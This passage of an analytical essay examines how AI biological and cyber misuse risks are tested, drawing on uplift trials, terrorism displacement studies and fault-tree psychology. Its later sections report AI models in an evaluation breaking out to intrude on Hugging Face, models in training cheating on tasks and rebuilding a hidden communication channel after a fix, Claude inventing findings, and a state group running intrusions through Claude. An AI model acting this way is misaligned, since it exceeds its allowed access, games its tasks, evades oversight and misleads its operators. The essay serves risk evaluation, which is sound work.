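Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these benchmarks is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little to the risk. A high score could mean that amateurs can now make a weapon with the model's help, or that the questions left out whatever makes the work hard. Anthropic describes a developer with such results as being in a "zone of ambiguity".

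Even a low score is less reassuring than it looks. The virologists who averaged 22.1% presumably know how to do virology. A model could get four in five questions wrong and still know as much as people who are competent in the lab, so it probably doesn't need a high score on this test to be dangerous.

### The stages nobody had tested

People who doubt that AI will enable biological attacks usually point to the physical work. Some of the skill it requires is manual and visual, and people acquire it by practice. A virologist also needs an expensive, well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that multiple-choice questions and written exercises did not test the manual skill, and that existing tests barely covered access to a laboratory, if at all.

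They did not fully accept the sceptics' case. Virologists who discuss the risk do not generally treat manual skill as more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

The most realistic of the developers' tests was Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers compared that reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic says that the participants with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. It calls the trial an imperfect proxy, because a written plan does not show whether its author could find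 the materials, do the laboratory work or persist when something goes wrong.

Outsiders could not easily judge the result either. Anthropic had set one of its danger thresholds at five times the internet-only group's score, which it reported as 25%. As Ho and Berg point out, participants would apparently have had to score 125% to reach the threshold. This could make sense if the scale has no upper limit, but Anthropic did not publish the scale or the grading rubric. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the range of possible scores seems unlikely to be one of them.

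### Higher scores and harder judgements in 2026

By mid-2025 the best models had beaten the average expert on the virology test, and in 2026 they beat the highest-scoring experts too. In April, SecureBio (2026), the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken it. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that this model beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks.

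Both models still get many answers wrong, so the benchmarks can show whether the next model is better. They can no longer support an argument that the models know less than specialists. SecureBio's other tests involve longer tasks, such as designing proteins or writing code for a laboratory robot. These are closer to practical work but still take place on a computer. SecureBio's scientists also questioned GPT-5.6 Sol themselves. They thought the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

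SecureBio's results also show that a model may score badly because it refuses to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about especially dangerous pathogens, but on the few it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. An evaluator who counted the refusals as wrong answers would have concluded that Opus 4 knew very little.

System cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model, show how these scores affect their decisions. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, CB-1, a model can help people make existing chemical or biological weapons, and at the higher level, CB-2, it can help them make new ones. In July 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI rates two GPT-5.6 models "High" for biology and chemistry in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* system card. Like CB-1, this rating mainly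 concerns help for people without expert training.

Both companies therefore now assume the danger that the older benchmarks were supposed to detect, and apply safeguards against it. They still have to decide whether a model can replace rare expertise, and tests that are easy to run help less with that decision. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists expert questioning and trials with PhD-level biologists alongside automated tests. According to *CB Threat Models*, none of the biologists produced a plan that the graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. Another page of the notes, *RSP Evaluations*, adds that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests, so concluding that the risk remained low involved judgement calls.

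The judgement has become harder with each stronger model. In its June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, depended heavily on a few experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, estimates that fewer than ten may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but they were concerned that no outside organisation had checked the conclusion and that Anthropic appeared to have added no new automated test for this level since May.

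The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests Anthropic did use. In a task on designing RNA sequences, the human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a limited computing budget. The reviewers estimated that the humans' resources were worth two to ten times the model's. If they are right, the model might have scored higher with a larger budget, and the test may have understated its ability.

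### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on the physical stages comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. They all received four hours of training in how to use language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

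The participants then worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how. Participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

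The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to suggest that AI hindered anyone, since one more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal. There were also too few successes to rule out an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

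The results for single tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To make better use of the limited data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than 2.5, though the estimated probability that it helped was about 86%. These figures are for a single task; for the core sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from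 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

The participants' records may explain why the models helped so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

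### What the trial shows about newer models

The models in the trial were already beating experts on several biology tests, yet novices who used them completed the core sequence no more often than novices who did not. A high score on a knowledge test was therefore not enough to predict a large benefit in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in such tests, but a novice may not know what to ask and, unlike an expert, may not notice a wrong answer.

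The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for roughly the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer systems make fewer mistakes when analysing sequences and users may learn to get more out of them. Wrong sequences were one of the main obstacles in the trial, so the benefit could grow considerably if models stop getting them wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the size of any increase is unknown.

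The trial also left out some of the hardest stages. Participants worked in an existing laboratory already stocked with the right supplies, and they did each task separately without joining the results into one project. The table compares the trial's coverage with that of the cheaper tests.

| Stage | Knowledge benchmarks | Trial with written plans | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the biology and solving problems | Yes | On paper | Yes |
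| Obtaining materials and a laboratory | No | At most on paper | No |
| Working by hand in the laboratory | No | No | Yes, as separate tasks |
| Carrying a whole project through | No | No | No |
| Releasing the organism | No | No | No |

These omissions bias the result in different directions. A novice without a ready-made laboratory would probably do worse than the participants. But an attacker might work for more than eight weeks, be more determined than a paid volunteer, and have some training.

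In the group without AI, five people with hardly any laboratory experience completed the core tasks using ordinary websites and videos. A 2024 Anthropic pilot study, in which eight people tried some basic laboratory work, had a similarly surprising result. Those with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did well. Measured uplift can be low because a task is too hard even with AI or because it is easy without AI, and the second explanation is hardly reassuring about the underlying danger.

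### Whether to make the tests harder

Righetti, who later became one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, argued in 2024 that developers were making tests harder in the wrong way. His essay, for a blog that Ajeya Cotra edits, describes a company whose model passes a biology quiz, only for critics to reply that the answers are on the internet. The company commissions questions that nobody can look up, then problems from real experiments, then work in a laboratory. Each time the model passes, people can still say that the real task is harder. He warned that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to act on. This is close to what happened with knowledge tests.

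Righetti proposed working backwards from the result that would convince people. In his ideal trial, non-experts would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory no better than a well-equipped garage. They would have to find the method and buy the equipment themselves. Hong and colleagues' trial was a large step towards this design, but it supplied the laboratory and the materials.

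In the earlier example, 60% of harmless models passed the test, and a pass raised the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to only 15%. If a harder test passed only 5% of harmless models but still passed 95% of dangerous ones, a pass would raise that chance to 68%. But the test has to be hard in the same ways as the dangerous task. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests facts that only a handful of specialists know. A person copying a known pathogen probably doesn't need those facts, so a model could fail the benchmark and still give that person dangerous help.

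Peppin and colleagues made a similar criticism from a more sceptical position. They reviewed the evidence published up to 2024 and found that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That finding is now out of date, but their criticism of the methods has lasted better. One early study reported that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it did not compare the models with an ordinary internet search. Later studies that made this comparison either found no statistically significant benefit or reported a minor one without enough detail to judge it. Peppin and colleagues asked for tests with proper controls and realistic conditions, and for threat models that state precisely how help with information would lead to physical harm. They wanted researchers to study every step between the two and to concentrate on AI systems built for biology.

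This kind of precision does not necessarily make a scenario too narrow. The harm depends on the links between the stages and rarely on a particular organism, since an attacker could choose another.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends surveying the scientific literature and expert opinion before testing specialised biological systems, such as those that design proteins (Smith, Rose and colleagues, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*). These systems differ so much that a test for one may be useless for another, and nobody knows which stage of weapons development is the greatest bottleneck. A survey could identify the riskiest types, which experts would then try to misuse under controlled conditions. The results could show which automated tests are worth building. The think tank also points out that a test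 may be dangerous if it shows people how to carry out one of the steps.

Smith and colleagues do not extend this advice to general-purpose models, for which they consider evaluations important. Their order of work is still a good remedy for streetlight bias because it begins with the question of which stages matter. But it depends on experts who can answer that question, and the laboratory trial gives some reason for caution. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. The trial's organisers were also surprised by how many participants grew cells without AI.

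Quick automated tests will probably remain necessary even if slower expert assessments improve. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted more experts to take part, but they also asked for new automated tests that target the bottlenecks, because people who need weeks to reach a judgement may fall behind the models.

### Acting on an ambiguous score

Developers still have to decide what to do when a model scores well on a test that may not mean much. Ho and Berg thought the evidence in 2025 fell well short of showing that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they judged that Anthropic was largely justified in adding its precautionary safeguards, because the tests covered a fair part of the process and the danger was too plausible to rule out.

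Righetti and Peppin and colleagues seem to ask for stronger evidence than this, but they were writing about different measures. Righetti was discussing steps as drastic as pausing development or withholding a model's weights from the public, which would also deprive people of its benefits. Peppin and colleagues did not want governments to require tests that lack scientific rigour. A filter on a narrow class of questions is a far less drastic step. In the invented example, a 15% chance that a model is dangerous would be a good reason to install the filter but a weak reason to stop developing the model.

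After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards with harmless and high-risk requests. The model responded correctly to 99% of the harmless requests, which suggests that such a filter hinders legitimate biologists very little. It refused only 66% of the high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

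## Do attackers switch when one route is closed?

When a biology filter blocks someone's request, they may give up, reword it, try another company's model, or look for a different way to do the same harm. The value of a narrow test depends on how often people do each of these.

Suppose that one route accounts for 100 attacks a year, and that a share *q* of the attackers would succeed by another route if a defender closed the first. Closing it then prevents 100 × (1 − *q*) attacks, which is 90 if *q* is 10% but only 10 if *q* is 90%. A test of that route gives the same result in both cases, but the developer learns most of what it needs to know only when *q* is low. Evaluators who test a single convenient route implicitly assume that *q* is low, while those who list every route they can think of assume that it is high.

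Researchers have studied this question for terrorism and for ordinary crime, and at first sight their answers disagree.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

Before 1973, terrorists and others hijacked an average of more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. American airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon did the same. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings occurred once American airports had the detectors. A later estimate put the lasting worldwide drop at almost eleven hijackings a quarter.

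These results concern hijackings alone. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how several series of numbers influence one another over time. A simplified version with only two kinds of attack has an equation like this for hijackings:

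*h*ₜ = *a* + *b* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *k*ₜ₋₁ + *d* *M*ₜ + error

Here *h*ₜ is the number of hijackings in a quarter, *h*ₜ₋₁ and *k*ₜ₋₁ are the numbers of hijackings and other hostage incidents in the previous quarter, and *M*ₜ changes from 0 to 1 when the detectors arrive. A second equation has the number of other hostage incidents on the left. In each equation, *d* estimates the detectors' immediate effect on that kind of attack, after accounting for recent incidents. If *d* is negative for hijackings and positive for other hostage incidents, attackers may be switching.

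Enders and Sandler found that terrorists switched to other attacks when metal detectors made hijacking harder. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. The extra hostage incidents alone equal roughly 85% of the drop in hijackings. These figures are not a full count, because the detectors also seem to have reduced threats and attacks on diplomats. Closing one route can evidently make some other attacks rarer and others more common.

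The detectors worked very well at preventing hijackings, but much less well at preventing hostage-taking. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that a kidnapping can bring a terrorist group the same things as a hijacking: a ransom, the release of prisoners and a great deal of publicity.

Attackers also switched targets after the American government fortified its embassies in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and military staff outside the protected compounds. These attacks were worse than the embassy attacks they replaced, which had usually injured nobody. An assessment of embassy attacks alone would have shown an improvement because it left out the assassinations.

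### How much weight the hijacking figures can bear

The counts combine attacks by every group in the world, so they cannot show that the people who took up kidnapping would otherwise have hijacked planes. Other events of the early 1970s may also explain part of the rise.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to following the attackers by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Using a different database, they found that some alternative attacks, targets and weapons became more common and others less common. They regard switching as "far from inevitable".

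Enders and Sandler's later work is another reason for caution. Using data up to mid-1996, they had estimated that metal detectors initially raised the number of terrorist incidents with at least one death by 5.6 a quarter. Because each quarter's count partly carries over into the next, the long-run increase was 5.62 / (1 − 0.406), or about 9.5. This suggested that terrorists had moved to deadlier attacks. When Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, added 14 more quarters of data, the immediate effect shrank to about 4.5 and was barely statistically significant. They expected the effect on hijackings to survive any such update because it was so large and lasted so long.

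CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website for rating crime policies, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and nearly 7 more attacks of other kinds. There was no statistically significant change in the total number of attacks. Attackers may have switched completely to other methods, or they may have switched only partly, with the data too noisy to show the resulting fall in attacks. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the five are not independent evidence.

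The drop in hijackings is therefore well established. The rise in other attacks is likely, but its size is uncertain, and 85% is not a reliable general estimate of *q*.

### What happens with ordinary crime

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time, target or method because someone has made the original harder. They have studied it mostly in situational crime prevention, which tries to remove opportunities for crime, for example with better locks or lighting, instead of changing the people who commit it.

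In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which together contained 574 checks for knock-on effects. They found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell somewhere the project did not target. A burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may avoid the next street too, because he doesn't know where the cameras stop.

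The 26% is the share of checks in which reviewers saw some sign of displacement, however small, not the share of criminals who switch. A project that displaced a tenth of the crime it prevented would count the same as one that displaced nearly all of it. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, projects tended to displace less crime than they prevented.

The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of projects. Each evaluation contributed between five and six checks on average, and these might cover different places or methods. If every project had five checks and the results were independent, the chance of finding displacement in at least one would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. If the positive results all came from the same few projects, the share of projects with displacement would be close to 26%. The true share could lie anywhere between, and an evaluator who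 relies on a single route needs to know about every kind of switching.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which keeps a collection of the underlying studies, explains that two reviewers independently recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. It advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide, because many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer.

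Even so, the review is good evidence against assuming that attackers always switch. It suggests that blocking the most common route often helps, sometimes more than the safeguard's designers intended. A capability test doesn't block any route, though, and it can't deter attackers who have never heard of it. Diffusion of benefit is a reason to install safeguards, but it doesn't make a narrow test more informative about the routes it omits.

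### Why some attackers switch and others don't

An attacker's motive determines which routes can replace one another. Terrorists who wanted a ransom or publicity could take hostages somewhere other than on a plane. But in the early 1980s, people who wanted asylum in Cuba hijacked a series of American domestic flights, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, many of them threatened passengers with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid, which metal detectors could not pick up. They still hijacked planes, but they changed what they carried on board because airports had made it harder to bring other weapons.

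Most of the offenders in the crime studies were presumably looking for an easy opportunity. Someone who steals from an unlocked car may walk on if it is locked. A group that has spent months preparing to attack a particular government has much more reason to look for another route. Tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly meant for attackers like that group, so the terrorism studies are probably the better guide for these tests.

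Enders and Sandler model a terrorist group as dividing limited resources among kinds of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If a government makes one kind more expensive, the group moves some of its money to another. The cost of the next-cheapest route therefore limits what a defender gains by closing the first, as with Schneier's safe. Taking away the group's money or members should reduce every kind of attack, which is why Sandler considers such policies especially effective.

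Terrorist groups can also move to a country with weaker defences. Similarly, a criminal who uses AI can easily switch to another developer's model or to one that anyone can download. A company that tests its model thoroughly may therefore stop that model from contributing to an attack without preventing the attack.

An attacker also needs the skill to take the new route. Enders and Sandler report that terrorist attacks rise and fall in cycles, which last longer for complicated operations such as hijackings than for simple ones. They suggest that this is because attackers and authorities need more time to respond to each other in complicated operations. But Sandler notes that press reports of a new technique let other groups copy it quickly.

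AI could shorten this delay. A criminal who can deceive employees but cannot search a network can ask a model for help with the search, making a route he could not use before a realistic substitute. The effect should be strongest in computer crime, where the model can do much of the work itself. In biology, the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gained little from 2025 models, so a person without practical skills may still find it hard to switch between laboratory methods.

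### Ordinary tools at unusual speed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of the spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days establishing its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

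The group wrote little malicious software of its own and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks. Its programmers concentrated on connecting these tools to Claude. Several copies of Claude worked on different targets at once, at times making multiple requests per second. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly get their capabilities by combining widely available tools rather than inventing new techniques.

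An evaluator who tested on the assumption that a state would use AI mainly for novel exploits, meaning new ways to take advantage of software flaws, would therefore have missed most of what made the campaign unusual, which was the amount of routine work that a few people could direct. The test would still have been of some use, since Claude did find flaws in the targets' systems and write code to exploit them.

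It is harder to say whether the cyber tests of the time would have caught this. Anthropic had already concluded from its evaluations that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every six months, but it was still struck by how quickly attackers used those capabilities at scale. Its full report does not compare the campaign with Claude's earlier test results. Tests of separate skills, like the 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues gave to Gemini, could have shown that a model could perform many of the steps, but they were not designed to show what happens when an experienced team connects those steps and runs them against 30 targets.

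A test with a high pass mark might even have been falsely reassuring. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and most of the attempted intrusions failed. An evaluator could reasonably have given that performance a poor mark, but a spy who can try 30 targets with little effort needs only a few successes.

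The campaign isn't evidence that attackers switch routes, because there is no sign that anyone had closed another route to them first. It does show that a capable state group with access to other methods may prefer a cheap, ordinary one. A scenario limited to the most sophisticated route is therefore too narrow even before attackers respond to any defence.

### When the AI system looks for another route

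In July 2026, OpenAI models left the route their evaluators had planned, which was to solve a set of hacking exercises, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says that, to measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses for deployed models. It later said it needed to improve its monitoring of internal tests.

OpenAI believes the models were only trying to solve the exercises. Even that narrow goal could be reached by many routes, and the evaluators had prepared for only one. Unlike a human intruder, a model in a test doesn't risk prison by trying another route. Each further attempt mainly takes computing time, and OpenAI says the models spent a substantial amount of it on getting internet access.

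An earlier episode at OpenAI is closer to a direct test of switching. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training received impossible tasks by mistake and used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this when their activity caused an outage, fixed the specific flaws involved and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the intrusion at Hugging Face.

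This is a single case from a second-hand account, and a human team might have done the same. But it gives the order of events, which the hijacking data cannot show. The same kind of actor, with the same goal, lost one route and soon had another. It would be unwise to assume that *q* is low for AI systems that act on their own.

### How to find out

The most useful evidence about attackers who use AI would come from tracking the same people before and after a developer closes a route to them. When Anthropic bans an account, its owner may give up, open a new account, use another company's model or go back to working without AI. Anthropic can see only what people do on Claude, so an attacker who moves to a competitor looks the same as one who has stopped. To tell the two apart, developers would have to share records and compare them with reports from victims and the police.

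Some of the data needed to answer this question may already exist. A public index of security reports lists 37 numbered groups under a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. If the company can recognise such groups when they return, it could record what each tried next. These records would still be biased, because a group that switches skilfully is less likely to be noticed. CSIS recommends that government agencies require incident reports and audit logs from the suppliers of advanced models, which would help to provide the missing data.

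Developers could also check for switching by introducing safeguards in stages. Suppose a company adds a new filter for some customers a month before the rest. If the first group then makes fewer requests for the blocked kind of help and more for related kinds, and the second group's requests do not change in this way, the filter is a much more likely cause than outside events. Enders and Sandler had no such comparison because airports around the world installed metal detectors within about a year.

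An experiment could measure *q* more directly. Researchers would give teams of security professionals an AI model and a goal in a practice network, and let them choose a route. In a random half of the trials, the researchers would close that route once the team had committed to it. They would then record how many teams still reached the goal, and how much time and money the teams spent on switching. Repeating the trials without AI would show whether the model makes switching easier, and using teams with different levels of skill would show who benefits most.

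Running the same experiment with AI agents instead of teams would cost far less, provided the practice network was properly isolated. Fifty trials with a closed route would estimate the share of agents that recover to within about 14 percentage points. That is easily enough to distinguish 10% from 90%, though not 40% from 50%, and a difference as large as the first would determine whether testing a single route is worth much.

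Such an experiment could underestimate how often attackers switch, because paid professionals may give up sooner than spies, and a practice network contains only the alternative routes that its designers built or overlooked. A high rate of switching would therefore be more convincing than a low one.

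## Do people notice what a scenario leaves out?

An attacker blocked from one route may take another that the defenders never listed. Evaluators who draw attack trees expect to catch such omissions by showing the tree to more people. Those who rely on expert judgement expect the experts to allow for them. Psychologists have studied how well people notice and allow for omissions since the 1970s, mostly using questions about cars, causes of death and political forecasts.

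### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. A fault tree resembles an attack tree without an attacker. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), each listing specific faults, such as lights left on or cold weather for the battery. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

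College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided them among the branches of a tree diagram of possible causes. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". For the group that did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches, that share should have been

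7.8% + 19.5% + 14.4% + 5.1% = 46.8%,

where the first figure is what students with the full tree gave to "all other problems" and the rest are what they gave to the three missing branches. The same researchers published the results again in a later paper, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
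|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the first pruned group, the share assigned to "all other problems" rose by about 6 percentage points when it should have risen by 39. In the second, it rose by 15 points instead of 53. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although participants had no new information about batteries.

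These targets come from other students' answers, not repair records, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. The full tree may also have left out important causes, so the 7.8% could be too low.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group should have given 44.1% to "all other problems" but gave 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. However, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while comparable students moved only 16%. With so few mechanics, that difference could be partly luck. The mechanics still accounted for less than half of the missing share, although they knew their subject far better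 than anyone knows AI-assisted attacks.

A second study with pruned trees found the same error, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start for any reason. If threat modelling works the same way, an incomplete list of routes will lead people to overlook the missing routes and to think the harm itself is less likely.

### Why the missing causes disappear

The original explanation was availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A fault that is not listed is harder to think of, so it seems less likely.

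Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, offered a more charitable explanation. Many faults could belong to more than one branch. A student who sees no branch for the starting system may still remember a bad connection to the starter but count it as a battery problem.

People may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. If so, they could reasonably infer that "all other problems" deserves little weight.

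Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was and recorded which causes people could think of on their own and, separately, how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguous categories made it worse wherever the designers had not managed to remove the ambiguity, so Hirt and Castellan were partly right. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

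The ambiguity explanation is less reassuring for an evaluator than for a mechanic. A mechanic will find the fault whatever he calls it, but an evaluator may remember an attack route and still put it in a category whose only test does not cover it.

The finding on credibility suggests that a note saying "this list may not be complete" will do little good. Such a note might help people who underestimate the gap because they trust the author, but people who can't think of the missing routes need help thinking of them. The students had also received a warning of this kind.

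Spelling out what a vague category contains does help. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so an event seems more probable when it is described more explicitly. In one of their studies, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. In the car experiments, too, a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two.

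A threat modeller can use this effect by replacing "other routes" with several named possibilities, such as help from an insider, a compromised supplier, or a tool bought from someone else. But the same effect can push estimates too high. The study of deaths doesn't show that 73% was a better answer than 58%. A team that divides its favourite route into eight parts and leaves the rest as "other" will also make that route look more important than it is. The fairest comparison describes every family of routes in about the same detail.

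### Why a detailed story is easier to believe

Omitting routes makes them seem less likely than they are. Adding details to a route has the opposite effect, although every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. For any two events *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*, given *A*) ≤ *P*(*A*).

People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and that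 the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year.

The geometric mean of the estimates, which reduces the influence of a few extreme answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The combined forecast can't be more probable, because it comes true only if relations are suspended. But the invasion provides a reason for the suspension, and without that reason the analysts apparently found a suspension hard to imagine.

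Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example describes Linda, a fictional woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

Critics object that many of these people understood the question differently. Next to "bank teller and active feminist", the plain "bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, which makes the popular answer logical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) add in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", which need not follow the rules of probability.

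Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the first objection. When they changed the short option to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error. When they asked people to choose a statement to bet on, 56% chose the longer one, although it could win only if the shorter one also won. So misunderstanding explains some of the 85% but probably not most of it.

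The forecasters' answers are harder to explain as a misreading of the question. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could have compared the two and taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". They also gave numerical probabilities, so they were less likely to have read "probable" as "plausible".

Asking about numbers of people reduces the error. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of respondents made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description. An expert could likewise estimate how many of 100 criminal groups that try to disrupt a hospital would begin by deceiving an employee, and how many of those would do it by phone.

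### How a vivid scenario crowds out likelier ones

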